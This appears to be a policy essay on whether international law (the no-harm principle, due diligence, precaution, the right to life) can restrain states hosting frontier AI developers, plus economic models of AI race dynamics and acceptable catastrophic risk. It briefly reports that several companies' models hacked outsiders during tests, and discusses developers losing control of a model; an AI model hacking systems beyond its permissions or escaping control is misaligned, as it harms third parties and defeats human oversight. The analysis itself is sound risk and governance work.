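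The court separated the question of whether climate change caused the event from the question of how much of the damage a particular state caused. Suppose a cyclone does $100 million of damage to a port, climate change accounts for 40% of the damage, and one state's unlawful conduct accounts for 5% of climate change. A simple calculation gives $100 million × 0.40 × 0.05 = $2 million for that state's share. The court did not adopt such a formula, and a real case would be much harder, partly because judges would have to separate a state's lawful emissions from those it should have prevented.

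The court also found that these duties are owed to all states (*erga omnes*). A country that has suffered no damage can therefore demand that another state stop violating its duty under customary law and promise not to do so again. It can also demand reparation for the victims, but not for itself. In the nuclear tests cases, by contrast, the court never decided whether Australia could assert a right on behalf of every country.

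The opinion did not name any offender or set compensation. Suing a large emitter remains difficult because the court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and few states have done so for climate disputes.

The UN Secretary-General sent the opinion to the General Assembly in August 2025. In early 2026 Vanuatu circulated a draft resolution to put the opinion into practice, including a register of climate damage. The United States urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw the draft.

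### A limit that governments agreed and then passed

Supporters of the Paris Agreement can point to an improved outlook. Health Policy Watch reported that projected warming under current policies fell by about 1°C between 2015 and 2025, and that countries with net-zero pledges accounted for about 70% of global emissions. UNEP credited the agreement with a "pivotal" role in lowering the projections, according to Carbon Brief. Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, but have grown by only 0.8% a year since then.

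Some of this would have happened anyway. Solar and wind power spread faster than even optimists had forecast, largely because they became cheap, though subsidies and targets helped lower their prices. Changes in method also affect the projections. UNEP's 2025 estimate was 0.3°C lower than the previous one, and a third of that drop came from a new calculation method, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

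The case against the limit is that emissions have not fallen, as meeting it requires. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion. The outlook has also stopped improving. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by the independent research project Climate Action Tracker, estimates 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, slightly worse than the project estimated from 2021 to 2024. The estimate falls to 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, and is still 1.9°C if they keep every promise they have announced.

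Both readings are partly right. The limit gave governments a common standard, and the court later used it to narrow their freedom to pledge whatever they liked. Emissions are probably also lower than they would have been without it. But governments agreed on the limit without agreeing how much each country should cut, and no one can make a country cut more than it wants to. For people on low-lying atolls, who asked for 1.5°C because 2°C threatened their homes, a slower rise towards 2.6°C is a poor result. A limit on a shared danger seems to need an agreement on what each country must do and some means of enforcement, as well as a number.

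Frontier AI has no measurable quantity yet on which to base such a limit. Independent research groups measure the world's temperature from thousands of stations, ships and buoys, and their results agree closely. Scientists can convert a temperature limit into tonnes of carbon dioxide, and governments can count each country's emissions. No instrument measures the chance of an AI catastrophe, so estimates of it remain personal judgements. Governments could count something else, such as the computing power used in training, but nobody knows how much danger each additional unit adds. If governments agreed to keep the risk below 1%, developers could not work out what they had to stop doing.

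## Whether the no-harm principle binds states that host AI developers

Suppose a firm is about to train a frontier model in a country that requires no licence for such work. Outside experts publish a report estimating a 1% chance that the model will kill ten million people abroad, either because someone uses it to make a weapon or because the firm loses control of it. The firm thinks the chance is a thousand times smaller. The government reads the report and does nothing. Another state wants the training stopped or, failing that, to see the evidence that it is safe.

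No international court has decided a case in which one state objected to dangerous AI training in another. The objecting state would rely mainly on the no-harm principle, because customary law binds the host state whatever treaties it has signed. The objecting state would have a fairly good argument that the host government must investigate the danger and regulate the developer, but a weaker argument that it must forbid the training. If the host were the United States or China, probably no court could hear either argument.

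### Does the rule cover software?

The no-harm principle grew out of cases about fumes, fallout and rivers. The 2001 articles on hazardous activities cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". CCDCOE's *Transboundary harm*, a guide by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, explains that this wording excludes harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. The articles therefore don't apply to a government that raises interest rates and causes a recession in a neighbouring country.

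Ten million deaths are physical harm on any definition, but the articles also restrict how the harm comes about. The International Law Commission wrote in its commentary that the activity itself must have a physical quality and that the harm must flow from that quality. For example, the articles cover the danger that a weapons stockpile will blow up by accident, but not the danger that somebody will use the weapons in a war. On this reasoning, a terrorist who designs a virus with the model's help is like someone using the weapons, so the articles might not cover half of what the experts fear. Loss of control is more like the explosion, because the danger comes from the model itself. But a model can hurt people only through the machines it controls and the people it influences, so even this comparison is arguable.

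The customary rule is broader than the articles. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice applied the underlying duty to naval mines, and Sulyok's *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* (2025) cites the case as confirmation that the principle extends beyond the environment. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* notes that most international law is neutral between technologies. The Tallinn Manual, an unofficial study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records its experts' agreement that such operations can cause transboundary harm without physical damage. The lawyer Beatrice Walton took the same view in a 2017 article on low-intensity cyber attacks.

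Governments are less convinced than scholars. In UN talks on cyber security, they have treated due diligence as a voluntary norm. The Netherlands said in 2019 that it considered the duty binding, but Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace. Custom depends on what states do and accept as law, so these doubts are a serious problem for applying the no-harm principle to AI.

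The Oxford Process, a group that includes Harold Koh, a Yale professor and former chief lawyer of the US State Department, tried to get round the deadlock. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, the group has issued several statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations, each with more than 100 signatories, and plans to take up AI as well. One statement, which Just Security published, lists due diligence among states' duties when cyber operations threaten elections. Because the signatories are experts rather than states, the statements do not count as state practice.

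The debate about states' duties in cyberspace has mostly concerned hackers who steal data or shut down computers. A government that doubts whether it must police every hacker could still accept that it must not let a known firm endanger millions of lives abroad. *Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias, 2023) examines due diligence obligations in the use of AI. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI and published by Just Security, concludes that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they let firms develop AI agents on their territory, and that qualification seems right for now.

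### A danger the government knew about

The objecting state must next show that the risk is significant. Under the 2025 climate opinion, this depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm, as the legal site Völkerrechtsblog explains. The expected deaths from the training are 100,000 on the experts' figures (0.01 × 10 million) and 100 on the firm's. The court did not prescribe multiplying probability by severity, but the 2001 articles also cover low probabilities of disaster, so the experts' estimate would easily qualify as significant and the firm's might.

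Nobody can check either figure, because the experts have only their judgement, whereas climate scientists have a century and a half of temperature records. The International Court of Justice has partly answered this objection by agreeing with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" of serious or irreversible harm. A government cannot defend its inaction by saying that experts disagree, because it is responsible for finding out which of them is nearer the truth. However, both courts were discussing environmental damage, and a plausible warning obliges a government to take the danger seriously but does not prove the experts right.

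The host state must also have known about the risk, or should have known. In *Corfu Channel*, the court inferred that Albania knew about the mines from evidence that included its close watch on the strait. The mines' presence in Albanian waters was not enough by itself. The government in the hypothetical case has read the experts' report, so its knowledge is easy to prove. Proving knowledge would be harder if the firm were training a secret model for internal use and no law required it to tell anyone.

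The International Bar Association's *AI accountability* notes that in the summer of 2026 Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, revealed that its models had hacked outsiders during tests. After that, a government would struggle to claim it did not know of the danger. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that the company leaders' own warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Those public warnings also make it hard for the leaders' home governments to call the danger unforeseeable.

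The Partnership on AI's staff point out that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and an AI agent may do something that nobody predicted. But in the Corfu Channel case, Albania did not need to know which ship would hit a mine, or when, to be held responsible. It should be enough for a state to foresee the kind of harm, because if it had to foresee the exact sequence of events, it would be less responsible for a system the less it understood it.

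### What the government would have to do

The objecting state would be complaining about the host government's own failure to control the firm. It therefore matters less that the firm is private and that its conduct, like its model's, is not automatically attributed to the state. Canada was in much the same position over the privately owned Trail smelter, and the 2025 climate opinion treats private emitters in the same way.

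The objecting state also would not have to prove causation, since no harm has happened yet. Causation would matter if the state later claimed compensation, though compensation is a poor remedy for mass death. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) looks for models of compensation in fields such as nuclear liability.

Most of the argument would be about due diligence. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, lists factors that raise or lower the standard, including the state's knowledge, its capacity to act, its control over the source of the danger, and how likely and severe the harm is. Nearly all of these point to a high standard for states that host frontier developers. Such a state is likely to be rich and technically capable, and it can switch off any data centres on its territory. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, adopted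 a resolution that calls for precautionary measures where activities may cause serious or irreversible harm. The resolution is not binding, though, and concerns the environment of areas beyond national jurisdiction.

A sceptic could reply that due diligence requires only ordinary regulation. A host government might ask firms to publish safety reports, have a public institute test some models, and say it has done what a reasonable state does. States have no established practice of licensing AI training against which to judge that claim.

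The International Court of Justice and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea both treat due diligence as an objective standard that does not depend largely on a state's discretion, according to Columbia Law School. A state must use "all means reasonably available" to prevent the harm as far as possible, in the court's words as quoted by the University of Auckland. For a state hosting an AI developer, these would surely include an independent assessment before training, continued monitoring, and a legal power to stop the developer. Just Security's article on AI agents recommends systems for detecting failures, limits on what agents can do, and human oversight of high-stakes decisions.

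The government in the hypothetical case has done none of this, so it would probably fail even a lenient test. A government that took all these steps before allowing the training would be much harder to fault. A difficult case arises when a government takes every available step and experts still put the risk at 1% because no one knows how to make the model safer. The only effective measure left is then to refuse permission.

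### What geoengineering lawyers have argued

Lawyers debating solar geoengineering have already argued over whether the duty to prevent cross-border harm can forbid a technology before it hurts anyone. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying particles into the stratosphere from aircraft. It might disrupt monsoons and damage the ozone layer, and if the spraying suddenly stopped, temperatures would rise quickly. One country could do it alone, and no treaty specifically governs it.

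Sulyok describes three readings of the duty of prevention. Under the strictest, states could not deploy the technology unless they could rule out significant harm abroad. Under a more moderate reading, they could deploy it with safeguards, such as the prudence, full disclosure and impact assessments that the International Law Commission recommended for atmospheric projects in 2021. Under the most permissive, they would only have to limit the side effects. Sulyok rejects this last reading because the duty covers the risk of harm as well as harm that has already occurred. Sulyok also cites the Bosnian genocide case, in which the International Court of Justice said that a state that took part in something cannot have fulfilled a duty to prevent it.

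Under the strict reading, the host state could not let the firm train its model, because even the firm estimates some chance of mass death. The moderate reading would allow the training after an assessment and with safeguards.

The strict reading goes too far as a general rule. No government can rule out a serious accident at a nuclear power station near a border, and the 2001 articles let states authorise hazardous activities even when their neighbours object. The genocide case is also less helpful for AI than for geoengineering, because a state that hosts AI developers only permits the work, whereas a government that sprays the stratosphere does the harm itself. State practice on geoengineering gives the strict reading little support either. The European Union, the United States and China have funded research on it, and the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended a moratorium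 in December 2024, which would hardly have been necessary if everyone agreed that customary law already imposed one.

The moderate reading could still lead to a refusal in an extreme case. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below about one in 10,000 a year, and most such accidents would kill few people or none. If the government's own assessment confirmed a 1% chance of ten million deaths, and no safeguard could reduce it, approving the training would probably not count as taking all appropriate measures. The objecting state's best argument for a ban is therefore that this risk is intolerable, but that argument depends on a probability estimate that nobody can verify.

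A court found Costa Rica in breach for failing to assess the environmental impact of its riverside road, even without proof of significant harm. Sulyok is therefore a little too pessimistic in saying that no judgment has yet found a breach of the forward-looking duty without material harm. But no court has held a project unlawful simply because it was too dangerous.

### The precautionary principle

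In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden make the fullest argument that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They start from the *precautionary principle*. Its best-known form, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". They argue that the principle now extends to public health and dangerous technologies, so states cannot wait for proof that AI threatens humanity. They compare this with the position of small island states, whose representative said in 1991 that they feared conclusive proof of climate change would kill them.

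Lawyers dispute the principle's status. Many environmental treaties contain it, and in 2011 the law of the sea tribunal saw "a trend" towards making it customary law. But in 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges thought that, at least outside environmental law, it had not yet been authoritatively formulated. In 2006 a trade panel found that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. Arie Trouwborst, a scholar of the principle, thinks that in general international law it applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite all of this but call it a general principle of international law, a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

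Lawyers also disagree about what the precautionary principle requires. Some think it only permits states to take precautions, which would help a host state defend restrictions on an AI developer against a trade complaint but would not help a state that objects to the developer's work. Others think it obliges governments to act. The most demanding version reverses the burden of proof, so the developer would have to show its model was safe. Druzin and colleagues favour this version for AI because developers hold most of the information, although they concede that it lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice refused to reverse the burden in the pulp mills case.

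The law professor John McGinnis objects that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, while experts do not agree that it poses an existential risk at all. Cass Sunstein, also a law professor, has warned that strong versions of the precautionary principle can forbid every option, since both action and inaction carry risks. Druzin and colleagues answer that Sunstein himself supports a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a fair reply to critics who rely on Sunstein, but delaying AI might also lead to deaths, for example by postponing a cure. A state should weigh that possibility before banning the training, but it does not justify skipping the assessment.

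A state that objects to the risk may not need to invoke the precautionary principle as a separate rule. Ignoring a plausible warning of serious harm is already a failure of due diligence, and arguing from due diligence avoids a dispute over whether precaution is a general principle of law.

### The right to life

Druzin and colleagues then turn to human rights law, partly because it has its own courts and monitoring bodies. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life, and the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets this as requiring states to deal with "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life. A state can violate the right even if nobody dies. The duty covers threats from private firms, although the firms have no obligations under the treaty.

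The European Court of Human Rights requires states to regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, and to make everyone concerned take practical steps to protect people. The court developed this rule for hazards such as waste sites, but the list would serve quite well as an outline for a law on frontier AI.

The cases give weaker support than the rule suggests. In the leading case, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip had already killed 39 people. When the danger is to a particular person, the court asks whether the authorities knew of a "real and immediate risk", and a 1% chance might not qualify. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered the threat that rising seas would pose to Torres Strait islanders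 in 10 to 15 years. They do not mention that the majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. The host state could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from AI, though less convincingly if a catastrophe might come without warning.

The victims' location is an even bigger obstacle to a human rights claim. Druzin and colleagues argue that a state is responsible for threats to life that cross its borders, and a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights supports them. The European Court of Human Rights ruled differently in April 2024, after six young people in Portugal sued 33 countries over climate change. It dismissed the claims against the 32 countries other than Portugal because the applicants were outside their jurisdiction. So although a worldwide catastrophe would kill people everywhere,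 those living near the firm's data centre could probably bring a human rights claim more easily than people abroad.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also gives individuals little recourse against the two main host states. The United States has ratified it but does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and China has signed it without ratifying it.

### Finding a court

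The objecting state could sue in its own name, since its people are in danger. The International Court of Justice also held in its climate opinion that states owe every other state a duty to protect the climate. The same reasoning might apply to a technology that endangers everyone, but the court has not said so.

An affected state might ask the International Court of Justice to declare the host state in breach, order it to carry out an assessment and consult, and issue an interim order suspending the training. The interim order matters most because training could finish before the court rules on the case. The pulp mills case took almost four years, far longer than a training run, but in the nuclear tests cases the court made its interim order within about six weeks. France ignored that order, but in 2001 the court held that its interim orders are binding. The court now looks for a real and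 imminent risk of irreparable harm before making one, and nobody knows whether it would accept a disputed 1% risk as real, or harm from a model still in training as imminent.

The International Court of Justice can hear a claim against a host state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain accepts it in general, and with exceptions. The United States ended its general acceptance in 1986 after Nicaragua sued it, and France ended its own in 1974 during the nuclear tests dispute. Russia and the People's Republic of China have never accepted the court's jurisdiction in general. If a state ignores a judgment, the winning state can go to the Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. A state injured by a breach may also take countermeasures, such as suspending some of its own obligations towards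 the host, but a small country's countermeasures would have little effect on the United States or China.

The most realistic way round this is an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, like the one Vanuatu obtained on climate change. The UN General Assembly can request one by majority vote, and the court does not need the consent of the countries that host AI developers. The opinion would not be binding, and the judges could find that the no-harm principle does not cover AI. But governments would probably file written arguments, as dozens did in the climate case, and would have to say whether they think the duty covers a model trained on their territory. Few have ever had to answer that question, and because customary law depends partly on what states accept as law, their answers would help to settle it.

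## When firms and states accept more risk than is best for the world

If no court can make a host state limit the risk from frontier AI, companies and governments decide for themselves how much risk to accept. A company that gets a larger share of a dangerous project's benefits than of its harm has a reason to accept more risk than is best for the world. Economists call the harm that such a company ignores an *externality*, a harm or benefit that falls on people who did not make the decision and is not priced into it.

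### Shares of the benefit and the harm

Suppose a project would bring the world a total benefit *B* and has a probability *p* of causing a total harm *H*, measured in the same unit. The expected harm is *pH*, so on average the world gains if *B* is greater than *pH*. In other words, it should proceed if:

*p* < *B*/*H*

This cutoff is the *globally optimal risk level*, the risk that would be accepted by someone who counted everyone's gains and losses.

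A firm that receives a share *b* of the benefit and suffers a share *h* of the harm compares *bB* with *phH*. It proceeds if:

*p* < (*b*/*h*) × (*B*/*H*)

The firm's cutoff is the world's cutoff multiplied by *b*/*h*, so it accepts too much risk exactly when *b* is greater than *h*. Suppose the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the benefit:

| | Share of benefit | Share of harm | *b*/*h* | Highest risk accepted |
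|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Firm | 2% | 0.1% | 20 | 2% |
| Host state | 40% | 4% | 10 | 1% |

These shares are illustrative, although 4% is roughly the American share of the world's population. If the project needs approval from both the firm and the state, the state's stricter limit of 1% applies. If the state lets firms decide, the firm's limit of 2% applies.

The calculation assumes that everyone agrees on *p*, that only average gains and losses matter, and that the only choice is to go ahead or stop. It also assumes that the benefit arrives even if the harm follows. If a disaster would destroy the benefit too, the same formula works with the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), in place of *p*.

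This result depends most on the assumption that the firm is selfish. If the firm gave other people's gains and losses a tenth of the weight it gives its own, *b*/*h* would become (0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ÷ (0.001 + 0.1 × 0.999), or about 1.2, so its cutoff would be only slightly too high. Many people who run AI companies seem to care at least that much about strangers, but they also have investors and competitors. Karpf (2026) observes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Dario Amodei is very concerned about AI's dangers, yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's sale of shares to the public.

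### When innovators are too cautious

The same formula can make a firm too careful. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers.

A drug company that captured 2% of the benefit of a new medicine but had to compensate everyone the medicine injured would have a *b*/*h* of 0.02. It would accept only a fiftieth of the optimal risk and abandon some drugs that would have saved many lives. An AI developer could be in a similar position with ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, if courts made it pay for every mistake while users kept most of the gains.

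Catastrophes are different because a developer's owners and staff are a tiny share of the people who would suffer, and nobody could make them compensate everyone else. If a developer captures 2.2% of the gains, as on Nordhaus's figure, it would be too cautious only if it bore more than 2.2% of the harm. Its incentive to take risks may also be stronger than its share of the gains suggests, because taking $10 billion of profit from a rival would make it $10 billion better off without an equal gain to the world.

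Liability can't fully correct this because shareholders can lose no more than they have invested, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Consider a firm worth $1 trillion whose project would earn it $50 billion but might do $100 trillion of damage. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would accept a risk of up to 0.05% ($50 billion ÷ $100 trillion). In practice it would go bankrupt after paying $1 trillion, so it would accept up to 5%. Doubling the possible damage would not change its decision. The law professor Steven Shavell described this problem in 1986, calling such defendants "judgment proof".

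### "Someone else will build it"

A developer can also argue that stopping would achieve little because a rival would build the same thing. Suppose the danger is *p* whether one firm builds the system or two do, and there is a 90% chance that the rival will build it anyway. Staying out removes the danger only one time in ten, so a selfish firm counts only a tenth of the harm it otherwise would. This raises its cutoff tenfold, so the firm in the table would now accept a 20% risk, 200 times the optimum.

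The argument is sound if the rival really is going ahead. But the rival may be using the same argument, in which case each firm builds only because it expects the other to. The argument is also weaker for the leading firm. Even if others would eventually build the same technology, everyone would have more time without the leader, since firms usually move faster when they have a competitor.

People worried about AI long took the race to build it more or less for granted. Among them, plans to actively slow AI down "have historically been dismissed and ignored", according to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*.

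Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then associated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled such a race in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, equal to the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A disaster is equally bad for everyone. If the winner's AI doesn't cause one, each losing team gets some fraction of the value of winning.

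When two teams know each other's skill, the level of safety the leader chooses depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose it leads by 0.3 and each team thinks a safe win by the other is worth half as much as its own. If the leader chose full safety, the other team could cut its own safety to just under 0.7, win, and be better off than if it lost. To remove this temptation, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the teams hated each other so much that losing was as bad as a disaster, the leader would have to cut its safety to 0.3, leaving a 70% chance of disaster.

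Adding teams to the race can increase the danger, partly because the top two are then likely to be closer together. Knowledge can also increase it, because teams that know how close the race is are more tempted to cut corners than teams that know nothing about their own or each other's skill. Openness alone may therefore not slow developers down, although an agreement to slow down would probably need it so that each side could check on the other.

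The numbers shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The model assumes that whoever finishes first takes the whole prize, though real AI companies can share a market, and that safety always slows development. Some safety work pays for itself, because an AI system that hacks strangers is bad for business.

### The boldest actor decides

Developers can take too much risk even when none of them is selfish. Suppose five developers care only about the good of the world, and each has to decide whether to pursue a dangerous project that is not in fact worthwhile. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty developers, it is 88%.

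Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the *unilateralist's curse*. They suggested that people in this position should sometimes defer to the group. If the five developers took a majority vote, at least three would have to make the mistake, and the chance of that is under 1%.

The independence assumption is too strong for AI. Developers hire each other's staff, read much of the same research and live in the same few cities. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance that at least one would wrongly go ahead would be 10% however many there were, and a vote would not help. Requiring every country's consent creates the opposite problem. If any one of the five could block a good project and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would wrongly block it would again be 41%.

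Actors who make no mistakes can still differ in how much risk they want to take. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman coined the term *free-driver externality* for this problem while studying solar geoengineering. Countries cut emissions too little because cutting is expensive and each wants the others to do it, which is known as the free-rider problem. Spraying particles into the stratosphere, by contrast, is so cheap that one country could cool the whole planet by itself. The country that wants the most cooling therefore sets the temperature for everyone, and the planet is cooled more than is best for the world.

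If four governments would each accept a 0.1% risk from AI, but a fifth would accept 2% and can build the AI alone, everyone faces a 2% risk, because the other four cannot offset it by being more careful at home. Weitzman proposed requiring a supermajority vote to go further, and a larger supermajority where doing too much is worse than doing too little.

Frontier AI fits the free-driver model less well than geoengineering does because it needs enormous investment and only a few countries can host it. That limits the number of possible free drivers. It also means an agreement among a few host states could cover most of the danger, at least until the technology gets cheaper.

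### How much risk would a planner accept?

Whether a government or firm takes too much risk depends on what level is best for the world. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to estimate that level. He imagines a planner who counts everyone's welfare and can use an AI that makes incomes grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

American policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1% chance of death is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of a year's consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10%, so the planner continues. As people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to extra consumption. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the loss from the risk then equals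 the gain from AI. If the annual risk were 2%, the loss would already be 12%, and the planner would never start.

How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. In that case, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33%. When γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

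The difference is so large because a γ above 1 puts a ceiling on wellbeing. In Jones's version with γ at 2, each doubling of consumption halves the remaining distance to the ceiling, and an average American is already six-sevenths of the way there. Even infinite wealth could add only the last seventh, while extinction would take away everything.

A second version of the model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble. The planner accepts it if the chance of extinction is below these levels:

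| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the last column, AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The planner then accepts a large risk even when extra income is worth little, because the value of extra years of life doesn't level off in the same way. Dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe count equally in the model.

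None of these figures measures the best level of risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use values of γ from 0.7 to 2, a range they think comfortably covers the reasonable estimates. But they warn that using γ this way assumes that people's willingness to shift spending between years also determines humanity's willingness to risk extinction, and there is no obvious reason why it should. Jones finds the results for γ at or below 1 unappealing because the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption.

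Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would consider it worse, which would lower the cutoffs. The figures also use the value Americans place on their lives. On this model, people in poor countries would accept more risk because they have more to gain from extra income, and rich people should be the most reluctant.

The most important omission, which Jones acknowledges, is the planner's option to wait for the AI to become safer. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is well above Jones's limits for growth alone when γ is 2 or 3, so at those odds the case for going ahead depends on AI lengthening lives. But a delay would only postpone the medical benefits. If AI would halve a death rate of 1% a year, about one person in 200 would die because of each year of delay. Ignoring lost income, a year's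 delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point.

### Would national self-interest be enough?

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even by the ordinary cost-benefit tests they already use. If so, ignoring foreigners, the explanation suggested by the *b*/*h* formula, is only part of why governments take too much risk. Some philosophers would justify more spending on prevention by the vast number of people who might live in the future, but Shulman and Thornley think the standard tests are enough. They consider the philosophers' argument unacceptable in a democracy because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

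The arithmetic for the United States is simple. Its agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. For 340 million Americans, cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is worth:

0.001 × 340 million × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

That is about 12% of a year's GDP, without counting foreigners or future generations. A government that cared only about its own citizens should be willing to slow AI down considerably if that would reduce the danger even slightly.

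Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion about spending. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a roughly 0.3% risk of death from Covid-19. If the risk of extinction from AI is 1% and spending could remove half of it, the optimal amount in Jones's model is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average optimal amount was 8.1%. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, generally because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The case for large spending therefore depends on there being useful safety work to fund, and nobody has shown that such work exists at that scale.

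If Shulman and Thornley are right, a host state that does little about the danger is failing its own citizens as well as foreigners, and the externality only partly explains its inaction. Officials may not believe the danger is real. They may also face elections long before any catastrophe, while the cost of slowing down would be immediate. Roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, notes that governments outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation abroad.

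Competition complicates the self-interest argument. If the US Treasury secretary is right that China would not pause, an American slowdown might let China build equally dangerous systems first, which would hurt Americans while making them little safer. This is the "someone else will build it" argument applied to a country, and it has the same weakness, since Chinese officials can say the same about the United States. It also doesn't justify skipping safety measures that would hardly slow American firms.

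The right remedy depends on why a government accepts the risk. If it doesn't understand the danger, better evidence might be enough to change its policy. A government that understands the danger but goes ahead because most of the harm would fall abroad needs another reason to stop, such as an agreement with the states it endangers. Both problems are probably present. The self-interest argument is still encouraging, because it means host states could reduce much of the risk without giving more weight to other countries' interests.

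### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies described their situation much as the race models do. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. It said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

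The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace that would still be much faster than today's.

The signatories included Amodei, several other founders of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that OpenAI had helped word the statement. By 4 August more than 1,300 people had signed, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

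The signatories were still a small minority of the companies' staff. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes first-day shares of 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, based on LinkedIn headcounts. Nearly a quarter of the early signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing.

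Experts interviewed by Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, said that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less careful rivals. A neutral body, such as a government, could check that all companies were slowing down and hold them to the same rules. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the workers' statement, also cited competition law as a reason to involve government, because it can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back a product.

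#### Could the firms simply stop?

Some critics think the companies are making excuses. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause at once, quoting their earlier promises to stop under certain conditions. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that the statement was too mild. He argued that a bridge would be closed immediately if engineers disagreed about whether it was somewhat or extremely likely to collapse.

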